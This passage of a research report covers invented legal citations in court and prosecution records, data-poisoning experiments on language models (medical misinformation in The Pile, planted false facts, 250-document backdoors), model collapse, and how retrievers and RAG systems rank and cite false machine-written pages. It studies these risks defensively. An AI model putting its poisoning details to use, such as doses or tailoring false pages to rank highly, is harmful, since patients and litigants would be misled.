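On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated the injunction that Wingate had gone on to issue and ordered the case moved to another judge. Two of the three judges joined the main opinion, which described the proceedings as "a botch job" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The third agreed only with the outcome and the change of judge. The court imposed no sanction and left open whether the Mississippi law is constitutional.

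Westlaw's standard notice includes the sentence "These citations are not attributable to the Court." This is true and useful for the great majority of marked decisions, but it would be false on an opinion such as Wingate's or Neals's, because the court itself had adopted the material. A database needs separate labels for rulings that rely on a false citation and rulings that expose one.

Charlotin's database also includes errors by judges outside the United States. In November 2025, Colombia's supreme court quashed a judge's order over two false quotations, though AI use is again only implied.

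### A false case from a web search

An English case suggests that invented text can pass more directly from a model into an official document. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, recorded a decision to continue prosecuting a child. The record referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a Court of Appeal decision of 2024. The child's lawyers received the record in October and could not find the case. The prosecutor then said in a witness statement that the citation was an error and that the intended case was *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision of 2009.

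The High Court gave judgment on 29 October. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. They reasoned that what mattered was whether the legal principles in the record were right. The child's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the rest. A correct statement of law can therefore cite an invented case, just as a true sentence in a medical paper can cite an invented reference.

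The court did not say where *R v J* came from. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the Guardian reported on 3 November that it understood the citation to have come from an AI response during an internet search. The court did not confirm this, and neither did the prosecutor in the statement Rose quotes. In July, the CPS had admitted putting AI-generated cases before the High Court in a separate extradition case.

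The route is plausible in any event. Charlotin lists Google's AI Overview as the source of two fabricated cases that a lawyer cited in *Choksi v IPS*, a High Court case of November 2025. Someone who sees such an answer may not have set out to use AI, because the summary appears above the results of an ordinary search.

If the Guardian is right, there are still two possible explanations for *R v J*. The model behind the search engine may have invented the case even though every page it retrieved was accurate, or it may have repeated a false citation from an already published page. Only the second would be contamination, and telling them apart would require the search query and the pages it returned.

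### Whether later courts repeat invented cases

Some lawyers fear that invented cases will spread as judges cite one another, but by June 2026 no court had relied on the most famous one, the fake Varghese decision in *Mata*. The UNC librarian found that only one other court had cited Varghese. That was the Fifth Circuit, which mentioned it as a warning when disciplining a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Judges had plainly read about *Mata* itself, which other courts had cited 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 by Westlaw's.

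That is good news about courts and the publishers' repairs, but Varghese is a very easy case. It was notorious from the day it entered the databases, and the opinion containing it mostly explains that it is false. An ordinary invented case in a signed order, such as the two in the Shahid divorce, is neither notorious nor explained to be false until someone appeals.

Counting how often courts repeat a fake case name could also miss most of the problem. Topaz and colleagues found that models asked for a biomedical reference almost always made up a new one instead of repeating a fake already in print. If models behave the same way with law, few invented cases will appear twice. A false statement of law could still spread without the fake name if a later reader cites the real order that contains it. The shareholders' lawyers in the Outlook case cited Neals's opinion in this way, but the company's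 lawyers then told the judge about the opinion's errors.

A real opinion with false contents is therefore a harder problem for a question-answering system than an invented case. An operator who restricts the corpus to official court decisions will exclude most invented cases on blogs and in briefs, but not Neals's opinion as it stood in early July 2025. A ranker that favours federal courts would even have ranked it higher. None of the cases here shows a system retrieving such an opinion and repeating its errors to a user, and all the documented readers who relied on one were people.

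Withdrawal helps only if the operator updates the corpus, and it can also remove the evidence that anything was wrong. The Fifth Circuit judges could read Wingate's first order only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion, and the main opinion calls the court "lucky" that they had.

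## What false text does when a model is trained on it

Withdrawing a court opinion does not change a model that has already been trained on it. How much the model retains from a false page depends largely on the other text about the same subject in its training data.

### How repeated statements become stored facts

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Whenever "methotrexate once a" comes before "week" in the training text, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model gives "week" a higher probability after those words. A page with "day" instead lowers the probability of "week". The software adjusts the parameters in the same way regardless of who published a page or whether it is true.

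After enough pages, the model has a preference between the two answers, which researchers can express as a difference in log probabilities:

Δ = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

A positive value means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. In an invented example, a model that gives "weekly" a probability of 80% and "daily" 20% has a value of about 1.4. If false pages move the probabilities to 45% and 55%, the value drops to −0.2 and the wrong schedule becomes the more likely answer.

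In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) used this measure on four small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took 52 established facts, such as the atomic number of gold, and paired each with a plausible wrong answer. They then continued training the models on text about only these facts, varying the share that was false. With 10% false text, the models gave the wrong answer 5% to 9% of the time. With 50%, the rate was 27% to 33%, and with 90% or more it exceeded 55%. The proportion of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly replaced one definite answer with another, and a user would have seen no sign of the error.

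The percentages in that experiment are shares of the text on the same facts, which is the share that matters most. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 100 million about vaccines and 1 million about a rare inherited disease. A million false tokens added on either subject would make up 0.001% of the corpus. But they would make up about 1% of the text on vaccines, or half of the text on the disease.

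Models are probably easiest to mislead about rare topics, such as a seldom-used drug, mainly because few accurate pages exist to outweigh the false ones. This does not show that rare facts are inherently easier to change. When Churina and colleagues gave every fact the same exposure to false text, models shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones.

### Medical misinformation in The Pile

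In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated a data-poisoning attack on The Pile, a widely used training corpus that includes medical literature from PubMed. TechSpot reports that the researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents.

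OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the false articles. In the first versions of the corpus, the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on these versions produced more misinformation about the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful content about medical subjects that the false articles had not covered. The team judged harm through a clinical review in which reviewers did not know which model had written each passage.

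The researchers then tested smaller amounts of misinformation. In the smallest test, replacing a million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", as quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*. Those million tokens were 0.001% of the corpus and came to 2,000 articles, or about 1,500 pages. The same percentage of the 2 trillion tokens used to train Meta's LLaMA 2 would be 20 million tokens. The researchers put that at 40,000 articles, which would fill about 30,000 pages at the same page length.

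The 4.8% increase in harmful answers could mean percentage points or a relative change. If 10% of a clean model's answers were harmful, an increase of 4.8 percentage points would bring the rate to 14.8%, but a relative increase of 4.8% would bring it only to about 10.5%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose. That is the total rate, not the increase caused by poisoning, so it does not necessarily conflict with the 4.8%. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the harmful answers came in response to adversarial prompts, so the rate might be different for patients asking ordinary questions.

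Tangermann's article also claims in its headline that this much false text leaves the whole model "compromised". The measured effect is much smaller but still worrying, because the false text was such a small part of the corpus that someone reading samples would be unlikely to find any.

### Why benchmarks missed the damage

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, or standard tests, that Alber and colleagues tried. A benchmark covers all of medicine, so poisoning that affects one topic may barely change the score. If 10 of 1,000 exam questions concern vaccines and false text turns two right answers into wrong ones, the score falls by 0.2 percentage points. Many of these tests are also multiple choice, and a model can pick the right option from a list but still write something false when a patient asks an open question.

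A drop in a model's exam score does not prove that false text poisoned it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B-Base on false statements about capital cities, then gave it MMLU, a general exam with 14,042 questions. The model scored 4.39 points lower than before, but a control model trained on true statements about capitals lost nearly as much. The difference attributable to the false statements was 0.31 points, which is within the range of chance, so most of the loss came from the extra training itself.

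Asking the model directly about the fact in question can also mislead, as Tian and Rizoiu found with a game. The goal is to pick the capital of a given country from eight cards, each naming a city. The trained model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four of the cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits its answers. Because the rule is fixed, any change in the choice must come from the model's answers.

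Eight models of up to 48 billion parameters were trained with 1,000 added statements for each false capital. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than matched models trained on true statements. They also made other wrong choices more often. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, more than the additional false-capital choices could explain.

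Some facts passed the direct test by a very small margin. In one set of runs with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the true capital's average log-probability lead fell from 18.4 to 0.15 for facts that the model still got right. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would have shown no change in those facts, but they were involved in 26 of the 63 game choices that switched from the true capital to the planted one. The doses of false text were very high (up to 35% of training tokens in some runs), so these results are little guide to the effect of a few stray web pages.

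A second experiment used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on text in which the false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. The resulting models produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

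A model trained on a false medical article might lose a drug's exact dose but retain the claim that the drug is safe in pregnancy. Similarly, a model trained on text about an invented legal case might lose the case's name but retain the rule it supposedly established.

### How many documents it takes to change a fact

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, varying the number of documents per fact. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, before their answers reliably matched an implanted fact, and more for implausible claims.

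Both experiments used fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of documents. Pretraining, the long first stage, mixes any false page with a vast amount of other text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing unrelated text into the training documents changed how far models adopted implanted false claims, such as the claim that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban they in fact rejected. The number of false documents used in fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how many false web pages would have the same effect in pretraining.

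Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). When this text made up 0.001% of tokens, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 63.7%. A hundred times as much text raised it only to 71.5%. Brand preference is a matter of opinion, though, and a well-documented medical fact may be harder to change.

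Graf and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, in models of every size tested. An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, so that, as with the word "bixonimania", no accurate text competes with it. Most medical facts are described in accurate text, so the finding does not show that 250 documents would be enough to change them.

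Warnings inside a document may not stop a model from learning false claims. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. This happened in every model they tested, including Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They also found that models learned claims labelled as fiction as if they were fact. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. According to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9% when documents named the real winner.

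A model fine-tuned on documents like the bixonimania preprints or the stamped Varghese ruling may not learn the warning along with the text. Pretraining may work differently. In a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one commenter pointed out that models consistently treat as true real events that would once have seemed implausible, although implausible claims are hard to implant by fine-tuning.

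### Whether later training undoes the harm

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers to instructions, which is called instruction tuning. Graf and colleagues measured how much of the planted preference remained after instruction tuning. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Share of false tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
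|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger model. If the trend continued, much bigger models would keep very little of it, but 1.3 billion parameters is far too small for a confident forecast. But TechSpot reports that neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt fixed the models in Alber's medical experiment. Different measurements may explain part of the difference, because Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences, while the clinical reviewers read what the models wrote.

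More training on clean text does not necessarily help if that text does not cover the subject of the false claim. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's studies, further training on text about other countries increased the number of answers that began with the planted false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, bringing the preference for the correct capital to at least 96.4% in models where false statements had replaced true ones. But these models got only 10.8% of game choices right, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, while clean models given the same extra training scored 88.4%. When the false statements had been added beside the true ones, the corrected models scored 82.7%, so they kept most of their ability to use the facts. The 10.8% result comes from three runs of a small model at a high dose. The same experiment was inconclusive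 in Llama and Gemma models because the extra training damaged their clean versions as well.

A developer who discovers a false claim after training can therefore probably correct the model's answer to a direct question about it. To check the correction, the developer would also have to test tasks that depend on the fact, such as choosing a treatment or calculating a deadline.

### Model collapse

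Synthetic text can harm a model even if nobody planted it deliberately. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023, in work published in Nature the following year. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) credits them with alerting the field that a chain of models, each trained only on the previous one's output, inevitably gets worse. Research on collapse covers all synthetic text, whether true or false.

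Rare facts tend to disappear first. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a drug interaction, and that a model writes 1,000 new documents, each with the same chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents cannot recover the fact. After ten such generations, the chance that the interaction has disappeared is about 84%, even though no model wrote anything false about it.

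Whether model collapse happens outside the laboratory depends on what developers do with the older text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse does not occur if synthetic text accumulates alongside the original data instead of replacing it. Some earlier researchers concluded that keeping the original data only delays collapse.

A simple case shows why accumulation makes such a difference. Let each "model" be a single number, the average of a set of measurements, and let the next generation draw an equally large set around that average. The first average has some sampling error, with variance v. If each new set replaces the last one, every generation adds another v, so the variance after G generations is G × v. If the sets accumulate, the newest makes up only half the data in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on. Its contribution to the variance shrinks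 with the square of that fraction:

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = v × π²/6 ≈ 1.64v

After ten generations, the variance is 10v with replacement and about 1.55v with accumulation. It never exceeds 1.64v, however long the process continues.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It proves that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It also finds that larger models generally suffer more when synthetic data differ significantly from real data. But the paper holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. The two sides also define collapse differently. The optimists accept a variance of 1.64v because it is stable, but a stricter definition would count it as damage because it is 64% worse than the original. *Position* (2025) attributes much of the dispute to such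 differences. It also points out that, in one well-known proof, a large share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to prevent collapse.

The web is closer to accumulation than replacement, since old pages mostly stay up and people keep writing new ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) analyses the case in which fresh real data arrive in every generation and derives a weight for that data above which collapse does not happen. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible, which seems too strong for a developer who has kept an older corpus and can retrain on it. The danger is greater for a closed collection in which model-written text displaces human writing, as might happen with patient notes.

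Keeping old documents in the training data as new ones are added preserves variety but does not remove falsehoods. The proofs assume that the original data is correct. An invented treatment from a 2024 article would stay in the corpus alongside the accurate pages, and its effect on the next model would again depend on how many accurate pages there were.

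## How search ranks, and models cite, machine-written pages

Every page in a training corpus has at least a small effect on the model, but in retrieval only the few top-ranked pages reach it. A thousand accurate pages therefore don't help if the top ten are wrong. How often synthetic pages reach the top depends on how the search system scores them.

### How search systems score a page

The standard formula for keyword search is BM25. For each query word on a page, it multiplies the word's rarity in the corpus by a score for how often the page uses it, then adds up the results. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With a common setting and a page of average length, using a word twice scores 1.4 times as much as using it once, and no amount of repetition scores more than 2.2 times as much. BM25 also lowers the scores of long pages, which match more words by chance. A writer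 who wants a page to rank highly therefore does better to include many of the rare words that people search for than to repeat one of them.

Developers often train dense retrievers on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real search queries with passages that people have marked as relevant. Training moves a query's vector towards the vector of the marked passage and away from those of other passages.

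A language model can also rank pages directly. In the simplest version, software gives the model the question and one page at a time, asks for a relevance score from 1 to 5, and sorts the pages by score. This takes much more computation per page, so operators usually reserve it for pages that a faster method has already found.

### Whether retrievers favour synthetic text

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that dense retrievers favour synthetic text in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2 rewrite every document in two collections, 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, then searched the originals and rewrites together. In a blind check of 50 examples from each collection, human raters almost always found the two versions equally relevant, so an unbiased retriever would have ranked them about equally.

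ANCE, a dense retriever, ranked a relevant rewrite first for 24.7% of the scientific queries and a relevant original first for 15.3%. BM25 ranked originals first more often, for 26.7% of queries compared with 21.0% for rewrites. But when monoT5, a neural ranker, reordered BM25's top 100 results, rewrites came first for 39.7% of queries and originals for 19.7%. The rewrites kept the meaning of the originals, so these figures show how synthetic text ranks in general, not how false text ranks.

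Dai and colleagues suggested that model-written text suits these retrievers because it is more focused and more predictable. Researchers measure predictability by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this into a general explanation, in which retrievers overrate pages with low perplexity.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result but disputed the explanation. They noticed that all four dense retrievers in the earlier study had been trained on MS MARCO. One of the four, Contriever, also exists in a version without that training, which put originals first for 27.7% of the scientific queries and rewrites first for 22.7%. After MS MARCO training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

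The training text mattered even more. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on the human-written Wikipedia passages, it ranked the right original first for 41.7% of queries and the right rewrite first for 14.6%. When they trained it on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages, it ranked the right original first for 22.1% and the right rewrite first for 36.7%. Perplexity explained little. On the scientific abstracts, the version that was more predictable to Contriever's own network scored higher only 42% of the time, less often than chance.

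*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examines why MS MARCO has this effect. It reports that the passages people had marked as relevant are more fluent than the rest of the collection and use slightly more specific words. Model-written text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever trained to pick out relevant passages can learn to reward the style along with the content. However, the link between perplexity and score was very weak (correlations of −0.02 to −0.03), so fluency can be only part of the explanation. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) points to another quirk of such training data: annotators label only some of the documents.

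Huang, Bi and colleagues tested five retrievers that they classed as trained mainly on relevance labels. All five favoured synthetic text on all 14 collections, although not always by a statistically significant margin. The preference was among the strongest on TREC-COVID, a collection of research papers on Covid-19. With one retriever, coCondenser, synthetic rewrites took about 67% of the top five places on that collection, with higher places given more weight. Results were mixed for general-purpose embedding models, which many RAG systems use. One of them, BGE, showed almost no preference on the Covid-19 papers.

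An operator can reduce the preference without retraining the retriever. Huang, Bi and colleagues calculated the average difference between the vectors of rewrites and originals, then removed that component from every passage's vector. Across five collections, this left 10% to 67% of the original preference, depending on the retriever.

BM25 tends to favour human text for a simpler reason, which is that people wrote the queries. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 reword the queries and Llama 3 rewrite the documents. With the reworded queries, BM25 and three other keyword methods tended to favour the documents Llama 3 had rewritten. In agentic systems a model writes the search queries, so an operator cannot count on keyword search to favour human text.

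When a language model does the ranking, the wording of its instruction can affect the result. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to score true passages written by people and false passages it had written. When asked about quality, it gave its own false passages an average of 4.09 out of 5 and the true ones 4.00. When asked how well each passage answered the question, it gave the false ones 3.00 and the true ones 3.27. Llama 2 scored its own false passages higher under both instructions on the same set of questions. Both models are now several generations old, but the wording of the instruction is worth testing in any system that ranks this way.

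### What happens as synthetic pages accumulate

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated a search index that gradually fills with models' answers. They took 200 questions from each of four general-knowledge test sets and had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, write answers. They added the answers to the index, searched it, had the models answer from the results, and repeated this for ten rounds. They planted no errors in the main simulation, so any false text came from the models' own mistakes.

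After the first round, there were five synthetic pages for each question. They took 81% to 86% of the top five places with the dense retriever BGE, and 20% to 58% with BM25. By the end, human-written pages made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. This is less surprising given that adding five synthetic pages per question in each round would bring the total to 50 by then, enough to fill every place.

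Over the ten rounds, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five search results fell by 21.4% on one test set and 19.4% on another, but the models answered about as many questions correctly as before.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a similar experiment with real web pages and newer models. The researchers, who work for the search company NAVER, used Google to find ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions from MS MARCO. They then added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds, so 20 of each question's final 30 pages (67%) were synthetic. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model of the kind a content farm might use, wrote the synthetic pages and answered each question from the ten highest-ranked pages. BM25 ranked the pages in one set of runs, and GPT-5-nano ranked them in another.

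The researchers tested summaries and deliberately false pages (data poisoning) separately. The model wrote each summary by combining several of the web pages into a fluent article. The researchers told it to act as a search-optimisation specialist and include rare keywords from the originals. Any errors in the summaries were accidental. To make a false page, the model wrote an eye-catching article without seeing the web pages, then replaced names and facts with plausible wrong ones.

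Yu and colleagues define three measures. The pool contamination rate is the synthetic share of all pages available for a question, the exposure contamination rate is the synthetic share of the top ten results, and the citation contamination rate is the synthetic share of the pages the answer cites. All three count every synthetic page as contamination, whether it is true or false.

| Pages added | Ranker | Synthetic share of pool | Synthetic share of top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Correct answers |
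|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| None | GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Summaries | BM25 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Summaries | GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |
| False pages | BM25 | 67% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| False pages | GPT-5-nano | 67% | 0.1% | 0% | 67.9% |

If the system had picked ten pages at random, the share of synthetic summaries in the top ten would have matched their share of the pool. When they made up 67% of the pool, they would have taken between six and seven places, but they took about eight. The gap was wider when they made up 50% of the pool. They then took 68% of the top places with BM25 and 76% with GPT-5-nano. The instruction to include rare keywords probably explains part of BM25's result.

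Although summaries came to dominate the results, accuracy with BM25 stayed near 68%. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, rated 67% of the summaries correct, compared with 52% of the original web pages. Removing all synthetic text from this experiment's pool would therefore have lowered the pool's average accuracy.

Under BM25, the false pages took 19% of the top places, far below the 67% expected by chance. BM25 cannot measure truth, so the difference must come from wording. The model had written these pages without the originals or their keywords, so they probably matched the queries less well. An attacker who copied a high-ranking page and changed only the dose would probably get it ranked much higher. GPT-5-nano kept almost all the false pages out of the top ten, but it may have ranked them low because of their style, so this is weak evidence that it could detect a well-disguised error. The judge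 rated 38% of the "false" pages correct, presumably because the altered details were often not the ones the question asked about.

With BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% as false pages were added, an attributable error of 2.6 percentage points, although only one citation in 200 was to a false page. The false pages may have pushed useful pages out of the top ten or influenced answers that did not cite them. Chance could also explain much of the drop, because accuracy varied between 66.6% and 69.0% across the reported rounds when GPT-5-nano did the ranking, even though almost no false pages reached the top ten. But accuracy with BM25 fell at every reported step as the number of false pages grew, which is harder to attribute to chance.

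### Models citing their own writing

Druck and Smith, of the search-marketing firm Graphite, tested what happens when a model retrieves articles written from its own earlier answers. In each round, the model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages, then expanded one or more of the answers into articles. Depending on the experiment's design, these articles replaced some of the web pages or joined the pool that the system searched.

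For questions that asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in a city, the researchers counted the answers as collapsed when all ten included the same items. For more general questions, they counted them as collapsed when every pair they sampled had essentially the same meaning. The answers collapsed in 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%). They did not collapse when the researchers added no self-written articles.

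The most realistic design made the new articles compete in a search. GPT-5.2's answers to 742 comparison questions had collapsed in 7.0% of cases at the start and in 73.9% by the end. In a design that replaced one web page with a self-written article in each round, 80.0% of comparison questions collapsed with Gemini 3 Pro and 91.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. (All these models date from 2025.)

After GPT-5.2 Chat received just one of its own articles, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7% when its own articles replaced every page. Its citation rate was also much higher for its own articles (38.9%) than for web pages that GPTZero labelled as wholly or partly AI-written (9.4%) or for human-written pages (7.4%).

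The self-written articles answered the question more directly, which could explain why the model cited them. To check, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score the pages and compared only those with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. The citation rate was still 38.2% for the model's own articles and 13.3% for other pages. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the model was responding to its own style or to an answer it would have given anyway.

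Older results from Chen, Jin and colleagues suggest that models choose machine-written passages because of the answer they contain rather than their style. GPT-3.5 showed little preference for its own rewrites of human passages when both versions contained the right answer. But it chose passages it had written directly from a question and its answer 75% to 86% of the time. Druck and Smith's articles also started from an answer to the question.

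Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, so their 79.6% does not estimate how often a wrong dose or filing deadline would take over. Their simulations also added no new human-written pages, whereas people keep adding them to the real web. GPTZero classed 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as at least partly AI-written, but it cannot identify which of those pages started as ChatGPT's own answer to the same question.

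The findings are more relevant to medical questions with several acceptable answers, such as which conditions could explain a symptom. In the simulations, an item that appeared in all ten of the first answers had disappeared by the end 7% to 10% of the time. For example, *Half-Life* was in every initial answer about the best video games of all time but had disappeared by the tenth round. Nine runs of a question about the best streamers on Twitch, a video site, ended with different lists, so which items remained was partly luck. A rare but dangerous diagnosis could disappear from a chatbot's answers in the same way.

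### When all the remaining pages share an error

A steady accuracy rate can hide changes in the search results for individual questions. In the *Spiral of Silence* simulation, the results gradually split into two groups. By the tenth round, the top five pages almost always contained the right answer to questions that the models answered correctly, but the right answer had almost disappeared from the top five for questions that they got wrong. This is why Chen, He and colleagues saw search results get worse while the number of correct answers stayed the same. In later rounds, fewer than 1% of questions changed between right and wrong from one round to the next.

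For questions the models got wrong, a user could often have found a correct page among the top results early on, but by the tenth round those results would usually have supported the wrong answer. Even when the models were right, human-written pages with the correct answer fell in the ranking, so an independent source became harder to find.

Agreement between pages is good evidence only if their writers worked independently. As an invented example, suppose a page about a court's filing deadline has a 10% chance of giving a particular wrong date. If three writers each looked up the rule independently, the chance that all three pages give that date is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If two of the pages are summaries of the third, the chance is 1 in 10. A lawyer who sees three matching pages cannot easily distinguish these cases, and neither can a model given only their text. Asking the model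 again does not help, because it will probably retrieve the same pages and give the same answer.

Errors like this can spread without anyone making a new mistake. Suppose a corpus has two pages on the dose of a rarely used drug for newborns, and one of them is wrong. If a content site publishes 20 faithful model-written summaries of the wrong page, the corpus then has 21 pages with the wrong dose and one with the right dose. A system that passes ten pages to the model may leave out the right one. In law, 20 summaries that correctly state a court's deadline all become false if the court later changes the deadline, even if it updates its own page.

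Correcting the original page would not correct the summaries of it, and a summary that does not name its source gives readers no sign that it needs changing.

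## What a model does with a false document it has retrieved

When a search about methotrexate returns a page that recommends daily tablets for arthritis, the page usually contradicts the weekly schedule that the reader model learned in training. The model may repeat the page's advice, give the weekly schedule, or tell the user that the two disagree. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict. An intra-memory conflict arises when the training text contained contradictory versions of a fact.

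Neither the retrieved page nor the model's stored answer is always reliable. If a court shortened its filing deadline last month, a page giving the new deadline is right and the stored answer is out of date. Retrieval would be useless if the model always kept its stored answer, but always following the page would make it repeat every false page it received. A plausible error and a genuine update can look identical in the prompt.

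*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts early experiments in which Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages and found that models still tended to answer from memory. Xie and colleagues (2024) attributed this to the crude swaps and found that models readily followed contradictory evidence when it was coherent and convincing. Language models can now easily write coherent false text, so the later result is more relevant to contaminated corpora.

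Marjanović and colleagues (2024), whose work the same paper summarises, found that a model's answers were harder to change by supplying a passage when its training text was inconsistent about the fact in question.

### One false document for every question

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* measured the effect on whole systems in 2023. The researchers used 1,500 general questions with Wikipedia as the corpus, and 1,534 questions about Covid-19 news with news articles as the corpus. For each question, they added one document written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Each system paired a keyword retriever (BM25) or a dense retriever (DPR) with a reader, either GPT-3.5 or FiD, a smaller model built to read many passages at once.

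The accidental errors were mistakes the model made when it wrote background documents from memory. In the most damaging deliberate method, the model restated a chosen false answer in ten different ways, with no attempt to make the text read like a natural article.

| System and questions | Correct, clean corpus | Correct, accidental errors | Correct, restated false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR and FiD, general | 49.7% | 47.4% | 30.5% |
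| DPR and FiD, Covid news | 23.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| BM25 and GPT-3.5, general | 28.2% | 28.3% | 3.5% |
| BM25 and GPT-3.5, Covid news | 32.6% | 19.8% | 8.6% |

DPR with FiD, which the researchers describe as the best system, was the best only on general questions. Accidental errors cut its accuracy by 5% on those questions and 15% on Covid news, in relative terms. On Covid news, BM25 with GPT-3.5 started with higher accuracy and lost 39% of it. The largest loss from deliberate falsehoods was 87%, for BM25 with GPT-3.5 on general questions.

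The added text could cause these losses while making up at most about 0.1% of either corpus because the reader model receives only the passages that the retriever selects. The restated answers came to about 3,000 of Wikipedia's 21 million passages, or one in 7,000. Ten passages drawn at random would include one of the 3,000 for about one question in 700. BM25 put at least one in the top ten for 96.8% of the general questions, because each false document had been tailored to a question in the test. Many questions have only a few good passages to compete with the false document written for them.

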